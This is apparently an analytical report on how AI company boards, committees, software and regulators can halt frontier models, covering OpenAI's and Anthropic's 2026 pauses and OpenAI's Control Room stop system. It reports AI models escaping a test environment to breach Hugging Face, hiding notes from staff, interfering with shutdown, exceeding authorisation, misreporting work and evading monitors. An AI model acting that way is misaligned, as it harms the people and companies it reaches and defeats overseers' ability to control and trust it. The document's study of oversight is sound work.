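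The founders arguably fit much of the definition of guardians too. They describe themselves in the S-1 as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and investors can't take away their 50.1%. Unlike the trustees, they have a lot of money at stake, so they would probably step in if the trust were about to wreck the company. But they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which may make them more willing than ordinary investors to give up profit. Anthropic warns that their interests may differ from those of other stockholders.

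Buyers didn't seem to mind. The shares opened at $111.50, about a third above the offer price, and IT-Online's *Anthropic valued at $2trn in record IPO* (2026) gives a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The high price doesn't refute Fried and Reiter, since investors may have noticed the risk but expected enough growth to outweigh it. Still, Fried and Reiter predicted that few companies would deliberately adopt guardians whom investors can't remove, and less than seven months later Anthropic came close to doing so in the largest listing in history.

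The argument about moderation partly holds. The trustees still face people who can overrule them, so they have reason to avoid extreme decisions. But they now have to keep the founders and employees on their side, and those groups may tolerate different decisions than investors would. If a model is dangerous, they might well accept a costly delay that ordinary stockholders would hate, but they are much less likely to accept the removal of a founder.

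If the trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei and he fought back, he would need the support of at least three other founders, presumably including Daniela, to use the Class F share. Together with enough of the employees' Class E votes, they could then overrule the trust, if thezvi is right about the filing. Anthropic's staff could therefore help their chief executive by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get Altman back. If four founders opposed him, or the employees withheld their votes, the trust's decision would probably stand.

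So Stein-Perlman's worry now applies mainly to contested removals in which most founders support the chief executive. While the founders remain united and popular with the staff, the trust probably can't keep any of them out of management for long. The trust could still matter if the founders fell out with one another, or if a scandal turned employees against one of them.

Public investors would have little formal say in these fights. They could sell their shares and, in the longer run, refuse to buy new ones. This pressure, too, is weaker than it was at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and $69.8 billion of purchases and lease payments due within a year, so it could go some time without raising more. Its commitments total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and it will eventually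 need either rapid growth or new investors to pay for them.

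## Who can order a model halted, and on what information

A board can fail to halt a model even when nobody overrules it. The company's rules may leave the decision to management, or the directors may learn about the model only after customers are using it.

### OpenAI's chief executive and safety committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, a decision to release a powerful model has four stages:

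1. Staff test the model and write up what dangerous things it can do and which safeguards would limit them.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel, assesses the remaining risk. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
4. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports. The board may reverse it or order a different course.

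Management also appoints the SAG's members and chair, and can decide without consulting the group. The framework specifically denies the SAG any power to "filibuster", so it can't halt a model by refusing to make a recommendation.

If OpenAI rates a model "High" in a dangerous capability such as hacking, the model needs adequate safeguards before release. Only a "Critical" model also needs them during development. Below "Critical", the framework doesn't require OpenAI to stop training, though management or the board could still decide to.

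Descriptions of the SSC's power vary. When it became an independent board committee in 2024, Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that it could delay a release until the model met certain safety criteria. Quartz listed its members as Adam D'Angelo, the retired US general Paul Nakasone, the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman and, as chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The 2025 framework lets the committee review decisions but mentions only the board as able to reverse them. Not For Private Gain writes that the committee "supposedly" has an approval right. OpenAI's terms with two attorneys general also cover this matter.

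The difference matters most when nobody acts. A release that needs the SSC's approval waits until the committee gives it, whereas a release that the board can only reverse goes ahead unless the directors find out, meet and vote against it. By then customers may be using the model, and withdrawing it is harder than withholding it would have been.

OpenAI's more recent wording is softer still. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It adds that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed with" the SAG and "overseen by" the SSC. This could just be loose drafting, since a blog post doesn't replace the framework. But "may" doesn't guarantee that a committee member would see a particular decision before it took effect.

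OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, refers to the 2025 rules for release decisions. It also gives the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversight of the most serious risks for EU purposes. Material changes to the framework go to these directors and to the SSC "for oversight", wording that again does not require either body to approve the changes.

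The most specific instruction to stop a model is for employees much more junior than directors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring rules under which a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity", so they can stop a run long before a director hears about it.

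### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written policy on catastrophic risk, has also given the main decisions to managers. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Before releasing a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need either body's consent.

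The board can still order a halt. Its safety and risk committee could order one only if the board had delegated that power. The trustees would have to go through the directors, as they would to remove the chief executive.

AI companies' safety policies tend to include conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The policies differ in whom they make responsible. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework sent plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities to internal councils, while Meta's framework from the same month left decisions about models with such capabilities to senior managers.

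Researchers at the University of Oxford and the research group SaferAI searched the public documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for named responsibilities. They found no named person or team with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model in use inside the company, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). They found one named role that could approve temporary use before an audit finished, but none responsible for withdrawing that approval.

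Someone may hold these jobs without the public knowing. OpenAI names its chief executive as the person who decides on releases, but an engineer wouldn't know from that who can cut off colleagues' access to a model in the middle of the night, and a director wouldn't know whom to call.

### Releases that the directors heard about late

Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, testified that she learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. The board had the right to delay the product in November 2022, but it couldn't use that right without knowing about the launch. Managers may not have seen the launch as a decision for the board, because ChatGPT put a chat window on a model similar to ones that outside developers could already use. That would explain why they didn't tell the board, but it also means that directors had a chance to stop only what managers thought was important enough to report.

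OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release, but it didn't reliably keep OpenAI's directors informed. Late in 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged in 2024 that they had. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, OpenAI's directors learned of the tests because an employee mentioned them to one director after a board meeting.

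Hagey describes two more disputes. Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork she found approval for only one. Altman also reportedly told Mira Murati that OpenAI's lawyers thought a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the joint board's review. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he denied saying so.

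Altman attributes his conflict with the directors to miscommunication, and he may have been honestly mistaken about some of this. Either way, the directors had to ask for documents to find out which reviews had happened. Toner's request worked because she knew that the additions existed and needed approval.

Under the 2025 framework, the SAG decides in unclear cases whether a model falls under the rules. A dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo would therefore go to people whom management appointed. The SSC can demand reports from management, but it must already know enough about an issue to request one.

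### Who collects the evidence

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed the report and later added OpenAI's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The company said its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

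In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams had taken on separate risks, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a team. The arrangement wasn't entirely new. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson described preparedness work as spread over several teams, with governance under the SAG.

Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture, which seems too strong if everyone reports to Jain. But the SSC now depends more on her and the SAG to combine the findings, and neither is independent of management.

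Sometimes management doesn't know what is happening either. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain traces the problem to about two months earlier, when models in training found a way to exploit their environment. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the agents had also left one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know existed. Even an honest report to the SSC in June would have left this out.

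OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test after learning how the attack worked, and the next attack may look different.

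Directors will never read most of this material themselves. Help Net Security reported that people at Anthropic reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week of what the company's internal coding agents had done. According to the same article, reviewers tend to accept an agent's explanation when it comes with the work. A safety committee that reads management's summary and recommendation together could easily make the same mistake.

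### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed four substantial halts in August and September 2026. Most involved reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks in simulated environments and receives rewards for good results.

| Halt | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | RL on its latest models intended for release, its largest planned RL run, and many uses of the unreleased model Astra | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, work on products | Two weeks for the main pause, longer for the largest run and some Astra work |
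| Anthropic's August pause | External tests of hacking ability and higher-risk RL environments | Training in other environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, tests and internal use of its most capable models where they had access to tools | Work outside that category | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Plans for more training from the same base model | OpenAI still listed it as held back on 18 November |

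In July, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had already paused use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could safely resume.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in its Astra model. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards during development for models at that level. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay the release.

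OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August. It later said it had restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. The managers who explained the decision included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety. The announcement doesn't mention the board or the SSC. Forlini called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

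According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese said researchers had to pause their work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. This is some evidence that staff will leave valuable work switched off when their own managers ask them to.

Anthropic said at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments. This doesn't quite contradict its earlier position, since stopping some environments is much narrower than stopping a model's training. Anthropic announced these measures as a company decision, and no role for the board or the trust has been made public.

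OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported. But the run didn't stop automatically, which led to what OpenAI called "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Someone shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

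A month earlier, OpenAI had told its teams to pause any such activity unless they could dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. They had the information and authority to act but weren't sure whether they should. If people whose job is to respond to alerts hesitate for two hours, a part-time committee would probably take much longer to get a run stopped.

OpenAI then paused other work with tools on its most capable models. According to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, it promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

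OpenAI itself decided that it had met its condition. Its agents had found ways out of the restricted environments during testing, and the company fixed those weaknesses before restarting. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses from that review that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

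OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would hold off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision separate from the training pause. Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was also more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

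According to thezvi, Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business. That seems fair, because companies often drop products that don't work well enough, and a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is both a poor product and a dangerous one. OpenAI also still had a new flagship to sell, since the model's predecessor was less than a month old. As with the training pauses, OpenAI presented the decision as management's and reported no order from the SSC.

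### No public halt against management's wishes

Management supported all four halts, so none was contested. There is no public example of a board, safety committee or trust halting an AI company's model against management's wishes.

This doesn't prove that the SSC has never done it. For *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, and Kolter declined to say because its proceedings are confidential. A committee can also have influence without issuing an order, because managers who expect it to refuse a model may hold the model back first. Outsiders would see only a voluntary pause.

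OpenAI could make these possibilities easier to tell apart without publishing the committee's discussions. For each halt, it could say when the SSC learned of the problem, whether the committee took a position before management did, and who approved the restart. It could also give the restart date, which would be especially useful because a board that agrees with a pause may still disagree about when it should end.

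Not For Private Gain called the Hugging Face incident the most significant test yet of OpenAI's new governance. It was a serious test of whether the SSC could learn about a danger in time, but less of a test of whether the SSC could halt work against management's wishes. Once the attack became known, management had strong reasons of its own to stop some work, including public attention and the risk of another breach. A contested halt would more likely involve weaker evidence, such as a worrying test result a few days before a profitable launch.

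### Competition and the case for halting together

A company that pauses falls further behind the longer its competitors keep working, and some of the safeguards it adds afterward are a permanent expense. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to produce output. With a fixed number of chips, those models could produce only about 83% as much output as before, a loss that a competitor without such monitoring would avoid.

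OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for this pressure by letting the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit the adjustment, but another company's release might still weaken the framework's justification for an existing halt.

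In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its safeguards. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

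That argument has some merit, since a pause by one company doesn't remove the danger if another soon trains a similar model. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, so a pledge that applies only to a clear leader may never apply to anyone. The change also makes it harder for a director to argue for a halt. Under the old policy, the director could point to a public promise and ask whether the safeguards were ready. Now the director may first have to show that the company is clearly ahead, using estimates that come mostly from management.

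The halts of 2026 suggest that companies can sometimes pause despite competition. OpenAI stopped twice without waiting for anyone else, and thezvi thought that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic in a strong position. But the stops were short or partial. Axios observed in August that both companies were taking precautions but not stopping.

OpenAI wants safety requirements to apply to everyone. Pachocki told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development "across labs and across countries". On 9 September, writing on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argued that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone and asked for mandatory national safety rules.

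At the end of that month, OpenAI proposed a more specific check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. According to thezvi, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also planning a shared standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

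Some critics object to slowing down at all. CBS News quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who dismisses warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who thinks companies should manage the risks themselves. Others argue that restrictions would let China get ahead. Thezvi, by contrast, thinks OpenAI's proposal would be far better than current practice if companies fully implemented it, but doubts that it would be enough.

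He also suggested that Anthropic could, without any new institution, hold back its largest models until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or somebody else caught up. A board might find this conditional halt easier to defend to investors, since the company could resume as soon as either happened. If the companies formally agreed to it, though, competition authorities might object to rivals coordinating their releases.

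Mandatory safety cases would also help a board. A director who wants a halt today usually has to persuade colleagues to interrupt work already under way. If a run couldn't continue without an accepted safety case, the director could refuse to accept a weak one, and competitors would face the same requirement. Much would depend on who had the right to accept the safety case. If the chief executive had that right, the board would still have to try to reverse a decision management had already made. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft will be hard.

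## Technical means of making a stop order work

When an authorized person orders a model halted, the order still has to reach every machine that runs it. In September 2026, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop one training run after its monitoring software raised the alarm. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a central system that it says can stop any research job within 35 seconds of an instruction.

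### How Control Room stops a job

Control Room acts on inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as an evaluation or an RL experiment. The job's code registers with Control Room under an approved safety case and receives an identifier, the job ID.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, its code sends a request with the job ID to an inference engine, which is a copy of the model running on the company's chips.
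3. Before producing anything, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends an instruction to Control Room, which marks the job ID as stopped.
5. The engine then refuses any request that carries that ID.

A job can use several models, and one engine can serve several jobs. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a stop applies to every engine and model the job uses. Other jobs on the same engines can keep running.

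After a stop, the researcher's own code keeps running and can still send requests, but it gets no output back. An RL run soon stalls because the model can no longer attempt tasks. A stop doesn't undo what the model has already done. If an agent had started a program on another machine, that program could keep running until someone found it.

OpenAI built the stop into its inference software, which has far fewer versions than the researchers' code and is managed more centrally. Many teams write the researchers' code and change it often, so a bug in one team's version could make a stop placed there fail. Avoiding Control Room would require running an inference engine without the check, and OpenAI says it scans continuously for such engines. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, which is another reason to keep the stop out of code that a model might be able to change.

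A system that refuses inference requests probably wouldn't stop pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because the model doesn't have to generate any output at that stage. A board that wanted to halt a pre-training run would still need an engineer to cancel the job on the cluster.

### The 35-second limit and fail-closed design

OpenAI measures the 35 seconds from when Control Room receives the instruction to "the moment when further progress is no longer possible", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions to reduce traffic to the central service. An engine can presumably keep using a stored permission briefly after someone stops the job.

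Storing permissions for less time would make stops faster but create more traffic. If a permission lasted 35 seconds and OpenAI cut that to one second, engines would have to renew it 35 times as often. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room is also fail-closed, so if the service crashes or somebody disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. If the engines kept running instead, an attacker could get around every stop order by crashing the service. But a serious fault in Control Room can interrupt research across the whole company, and a long interruption would tempt engineers to switch off the check.

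At the time of the announcement, OpenAI said the fail-closed design was working for all research on its most advanced models and would reach its other research within days. Control Room doesn't cover the systems that serve customers. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI has separate tools for taking those systems offline, but the company didn't say how long they take.

All these figures come from OpenAI. The technology publication CIOL noted that OpenAI had not released any independent test results or said how often it had used Control Room or how many stops had followed false alarms.

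### What a board has to delegate

The software accounts for very little of the time that a board would need to stop a job.

| Who decides | Time from the alert to the last output |
|---|---|
| A monitoring system that orders a stop immediately | Up to 35 seconds |
| Staff who spend 30 minutes checking the alert | Up to 30 minutes and 35 seconds |
| Staff in the September incident, before Control Room | About 2.5 hours |
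| A board that needs 24 hours to meet | Just over 24 hours |

OpenAI's August rule for checking alerts set a 30-minute window. Goryachev (2026) writes in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that OpenAI described the same window to 31 members of Congress on 2 September and said it was working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. Control Room lets a monitoring system order a stop by itself, so some stops may no longer have to wait for a person. OpenAI didn't say in November how long a decision should take, so it is unclear whether the 30-minute rule still applies to stops that need a person's decision.

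Twenty-four hours is about 2,500 times as long as Control Room's 35 seconds and about 47 times as long as the route with a 30-minute check. Eliminating the software delay would save a board almost no time, because it spends nearly all of its time hearing about the problem, meeting and deciding.

A board that takes a day to act can sometimes still prevent a breach. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the alert came more than 30 hours before the breach, so a board that heard immediately and met within 24 hours could have stopped the agents a few hours before it happened. In September, a board would have been too late because the alert came about 12 minutes after the model's request to the outside chatbot, according to CIOL. Even an automatic stop would have come after that first request, though it could have prevented the next two and a half hours of activity.

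A board therefore has to delegate the first stop. It should decide in advance which alerts stop a job automatically and which employees can stop one on their own judgement. It should also tell those employees that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake, so that they don't hesitate as staff did in September. The directors can keep the slower decisions, such as how long a halt lasts and what has to change before work resumes.

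Containment can give directors more time to decide whether to issue a stop order. OpenAI now thinks companies should train their most advanced models without live internet access. If the barriers work and a model can't reach anything outside its cluster, directors can spend a day deliberating with much less danger.

Delegation also depends on a person or a system noticing the problem. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's monitoring reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and other software looks for warning signs in the model's internal state. An automated investigator then examines anything suspicious and can page staff.

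A fast switch doesn't help against an attack that nobody has detected, and Anthropic's results suggest that monitoring can miss many attacks. For its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that the system never caught half of the attacks and caught only eight of them every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results don't give a detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour, and they are weak evidence about OpenAI's newer system.

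### Who may stop a job and who may restart it

Accounts of Control Room say that a person can order a stop, but they don't specify which roles can. They also don't say who can restore a stopped job's permission, or whether a researcher can register the same experiment again under a new ID. If re-registering is easy, a chief executive who disagreed with the board could have the work running again within minutes.

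Safety cases may give a board firmer control. OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. If Control Room enforces this strictly, withdrawing the approval should prevent anyone from registering the job again. Whoever approves safety cases would then have more lasting control over a project than whoever can stop its individual jobs.

No public document gives a director or committee the technical ability to stop or restart a job without management. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, told the Associated Press that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Kolter can also attend the operating company's board meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. These rights help him learn about problems, but he would still need an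 employee to act on any request.

If OpenAI gave each member of the SSC a login that stops jobs, one director who misread an alert or wanted an advantage in a boardroom quarrel could shut down the company's research. A hacker who stole the login could do the same.

Two-person authorisation reduces these risks. The software carries out a command only after two people have approved it separately, as many banks require for large payments. If both people report to the chief executive, this protects the company from one rogue engineer but does not help a board in a dispute with management.

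Separately held keys can give outsiders a part in the decision. Each keyholder has a secret digital key, and the system accepts a command only if enough keyholders sign it. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, already uses a similar arrangement. It can use the system's master key only when at least three of seven outside volunteers are present with their cards.

The number of signatures matters a lot. Suppose OpenAI gave keys to a safety manager, the chair of the SSC and an outside monitor, and each was reachable at short notice 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of reaching enough of them would be:

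- 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% if any one of them could act alone
- 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2% if two had to agree
- 0.9³ = 72.9% if all three had to agree

Requiring more signatures makes mistakes less likely, but it also raises the chance that a necessary command won't go through. This is a good reason to have different rules for stopping and restarting. Any one keyholder could stop a job, while a restart would need two signatures, including one from the SSC. The job would stay off until the SSC agreed to resume it, even if management wanted to do so sooner.

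Three keyholders who can each stop a job will make more mistaken stops than one. The company could limit the damage from these mistakes by having a stop expire after, say, 48 hours unless a second keyholder confirmed it, though management could then try to wait for a lone keyholder's stop to expire.

Capture is harder to prevent. Management might choose the keyholders, or pay them well enough that they hesitate to cause trouble. The engineers who maintain Control Room could also change the software to work without the keys. An outside auditor would have to inspect the running system regularly and report to the board, because otherwise the directors would have only management's word that their keys still worked.

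Keyholders can also fall ill or lose their keys, which could leave thousands of chips idle if a restart requires a particular person. Spare keyholders would reduce this risk, but each one adds a key that somebody could steal.

### Copies outside the company's control

Control Room works only where OpenAI controls the inference software. It can cover chips that OpenAI rents from a cloud provider if OpenAI runs the inference software on them, but not a copy of the model weights that another company runs with its own software.

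Microsoft is the most important example of a partner whose cooperation a stop order might need. Under terms it announced with OpenAI in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also offers OpenAI's models to its own customers through its cloud. To withdraw a released model everywhere, OpenAI's board would need Microsoft to stop serving it too, and whether OpenAI could insist on this would depend on their contract. Microsoft also offered to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023. A partner that could both run the models and hire the staff might continue much of the work that a board had tried to stop.

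The board has more control before the weights leave the company. It could require a safety review before each transfer to a partner. It could also negotiate a clause requiring the partner to suspend a model within a fixed time of notice from the SSC. Partners would probably resist such a clause or want compensation, because their customers might be using the model to run a hospital's records or a bank's call centre.

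Models hosted on other companies' clouds can raise the same problem. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models through Amazon and Google as well as directly. For each such service, directors would need to know whose employees can take a model offline and how quickly the contract requires them to do it.

Customers can stop some AI activity themselves. Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells an "Agent Kill Switch", which targets the resources an AI agent needs to operate, according to Axios. Such a tool can be useful whichever company supplies the model, but the customer decides when to use it, so it doesn't help an AI company's board enforce a halt.

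A company cannot recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, once others have copies. OpenAI published two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It could remove its official copies, but people who had already downloaded the models could keep running them. A board can therefore effectively halt such a model only before publication. Stolen weights would be just as hard to recover, and Kolter has named model-weight security as one of the SSC's concerns.

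### Stop functions in hardware

A stop function in the chips could also cover some machines that run other companies' software. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in 2025 that future AI infrastructure would need real-time kill switches in its hardware, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. The argument for hardware switches is that a software stop works only if the machines underneath it are secure. Ho also wanted better ways to monitor the hardware, so that operators could catch early signs of bad behaviour.

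Some researchers have proposed chips that need a regularly renewed licence. The chip would check a digital signature on the licence and stop, or slow down, when the licence expired. The keyholder would halt a cluster by not signing the next licence. A board committee could hold one of the keys, and the chips would stop even if the company's engineers refused to help.

The length of the licence would set the maximum delay, much as stored permissions do in Control Room. With a 24-hour licence, a cluster could run for almost a day after the committee decided to halt it. Shorter licences would stop it sooner, but a brief failure of the signing system could then shut down a data centre.

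These ideas seem much further from practical use than Control Room. Ho described what future systems would need, and his proposals also need chip makers and other suppliers to cooperate. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publicly opposed kill switches in chips in August 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them. In November 2026, The Indian Express listed Nvidia among several companies that had developed kill switches for AI, but software that stops an agent is very different from a chip that an outsider can turn off.

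Licences that cover whole chips would also be a crude tool for a board, because withholding them would stop everything running on those chips. A committee that wanted to halt one experiment might have to interrupt services for millions of customers. Management would know that directors would probably hesitate to do this except in an emergency.

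## Enforcement by courts, attorneys general and regulators

Directors who can't get a decision carried out inside the company can look for help outside it. Courts, state attorneys general and regulators don't work for the chief executive, and they can do three different things:

- uphold a decision that an internal body has already made, for instance by ordering managers to respect a safety committee's veto
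- punish the company for ignoring its own rules
- order a halt themselves, whatever the company's own bodies have decided

A committee that has blocked a model mainly needs somebody to uphold its decision, but the newest state laws mostly offer fines.

| Instrument | Uphold an internal decision | Punish the company | Order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit over who holds an office (section 225) | Yes, for removals | No | No |
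| OpenAI's 2025 terms with two attorneys general | Yes, through a court | No fixed penalty | No |
| Stockholder lawsuit at a PBC (section 367) | Possibly | Rarely | Possibly, through a court |
| State AI safety laws | Only indirectly | Yes | No |
| California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes, if the judge agrees |
| European Commission | No | Yes | Yes, in the EU market |
| White House accord and embedded evaluators | No | No | No |

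### OpenAI's terms with two attorneys general

A state's attorney general is its chief law officer and supervises charities. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 changed what a charity owned and controlled, so the company needed to avoid objections from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists its conditions. In California, Rob Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI (California Department of Justice, 2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions in all.

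The memorandum ties the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the operating company's directors to a special class of shares, Class N. Only the Foundation's board can give up those shares. According to Fried and Reiter, other stockholders can also remove directors, but only with two-thirds of their votes, and no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation could refill the seats immediately.

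The memorandum also clears up some of the confusion about the SSC's powers. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The operating company must also sign a contract with the Foundation that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, so on paper such a release should wait for the committee's consent.

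OpenAI has to give California's attorney general a copy of the contract, but Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that the public still didn't know how OpenAI defined "safety and security". It is also unclear whether the SSC can halt training, because the memorandum mentions only halting a release. The SSC oversees how OpenAI develops models as well, so it could argue that a pause in training is one of the measures it may require, but management could argue that it isn't.

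California's attorney general gets at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the operating company
- a change to its mission
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially weakens its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The 21 days don't start until the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts to study it at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI must also tell him in advance about material changes to the SSC's authority, though the memorandum doesn't specify how far in advance. Notice doesn't give him a veto, so to stop a change he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court in time. OpenAI doesn't have to notify him before it dismisses a chief executive or releases a model that the SSC opposed.

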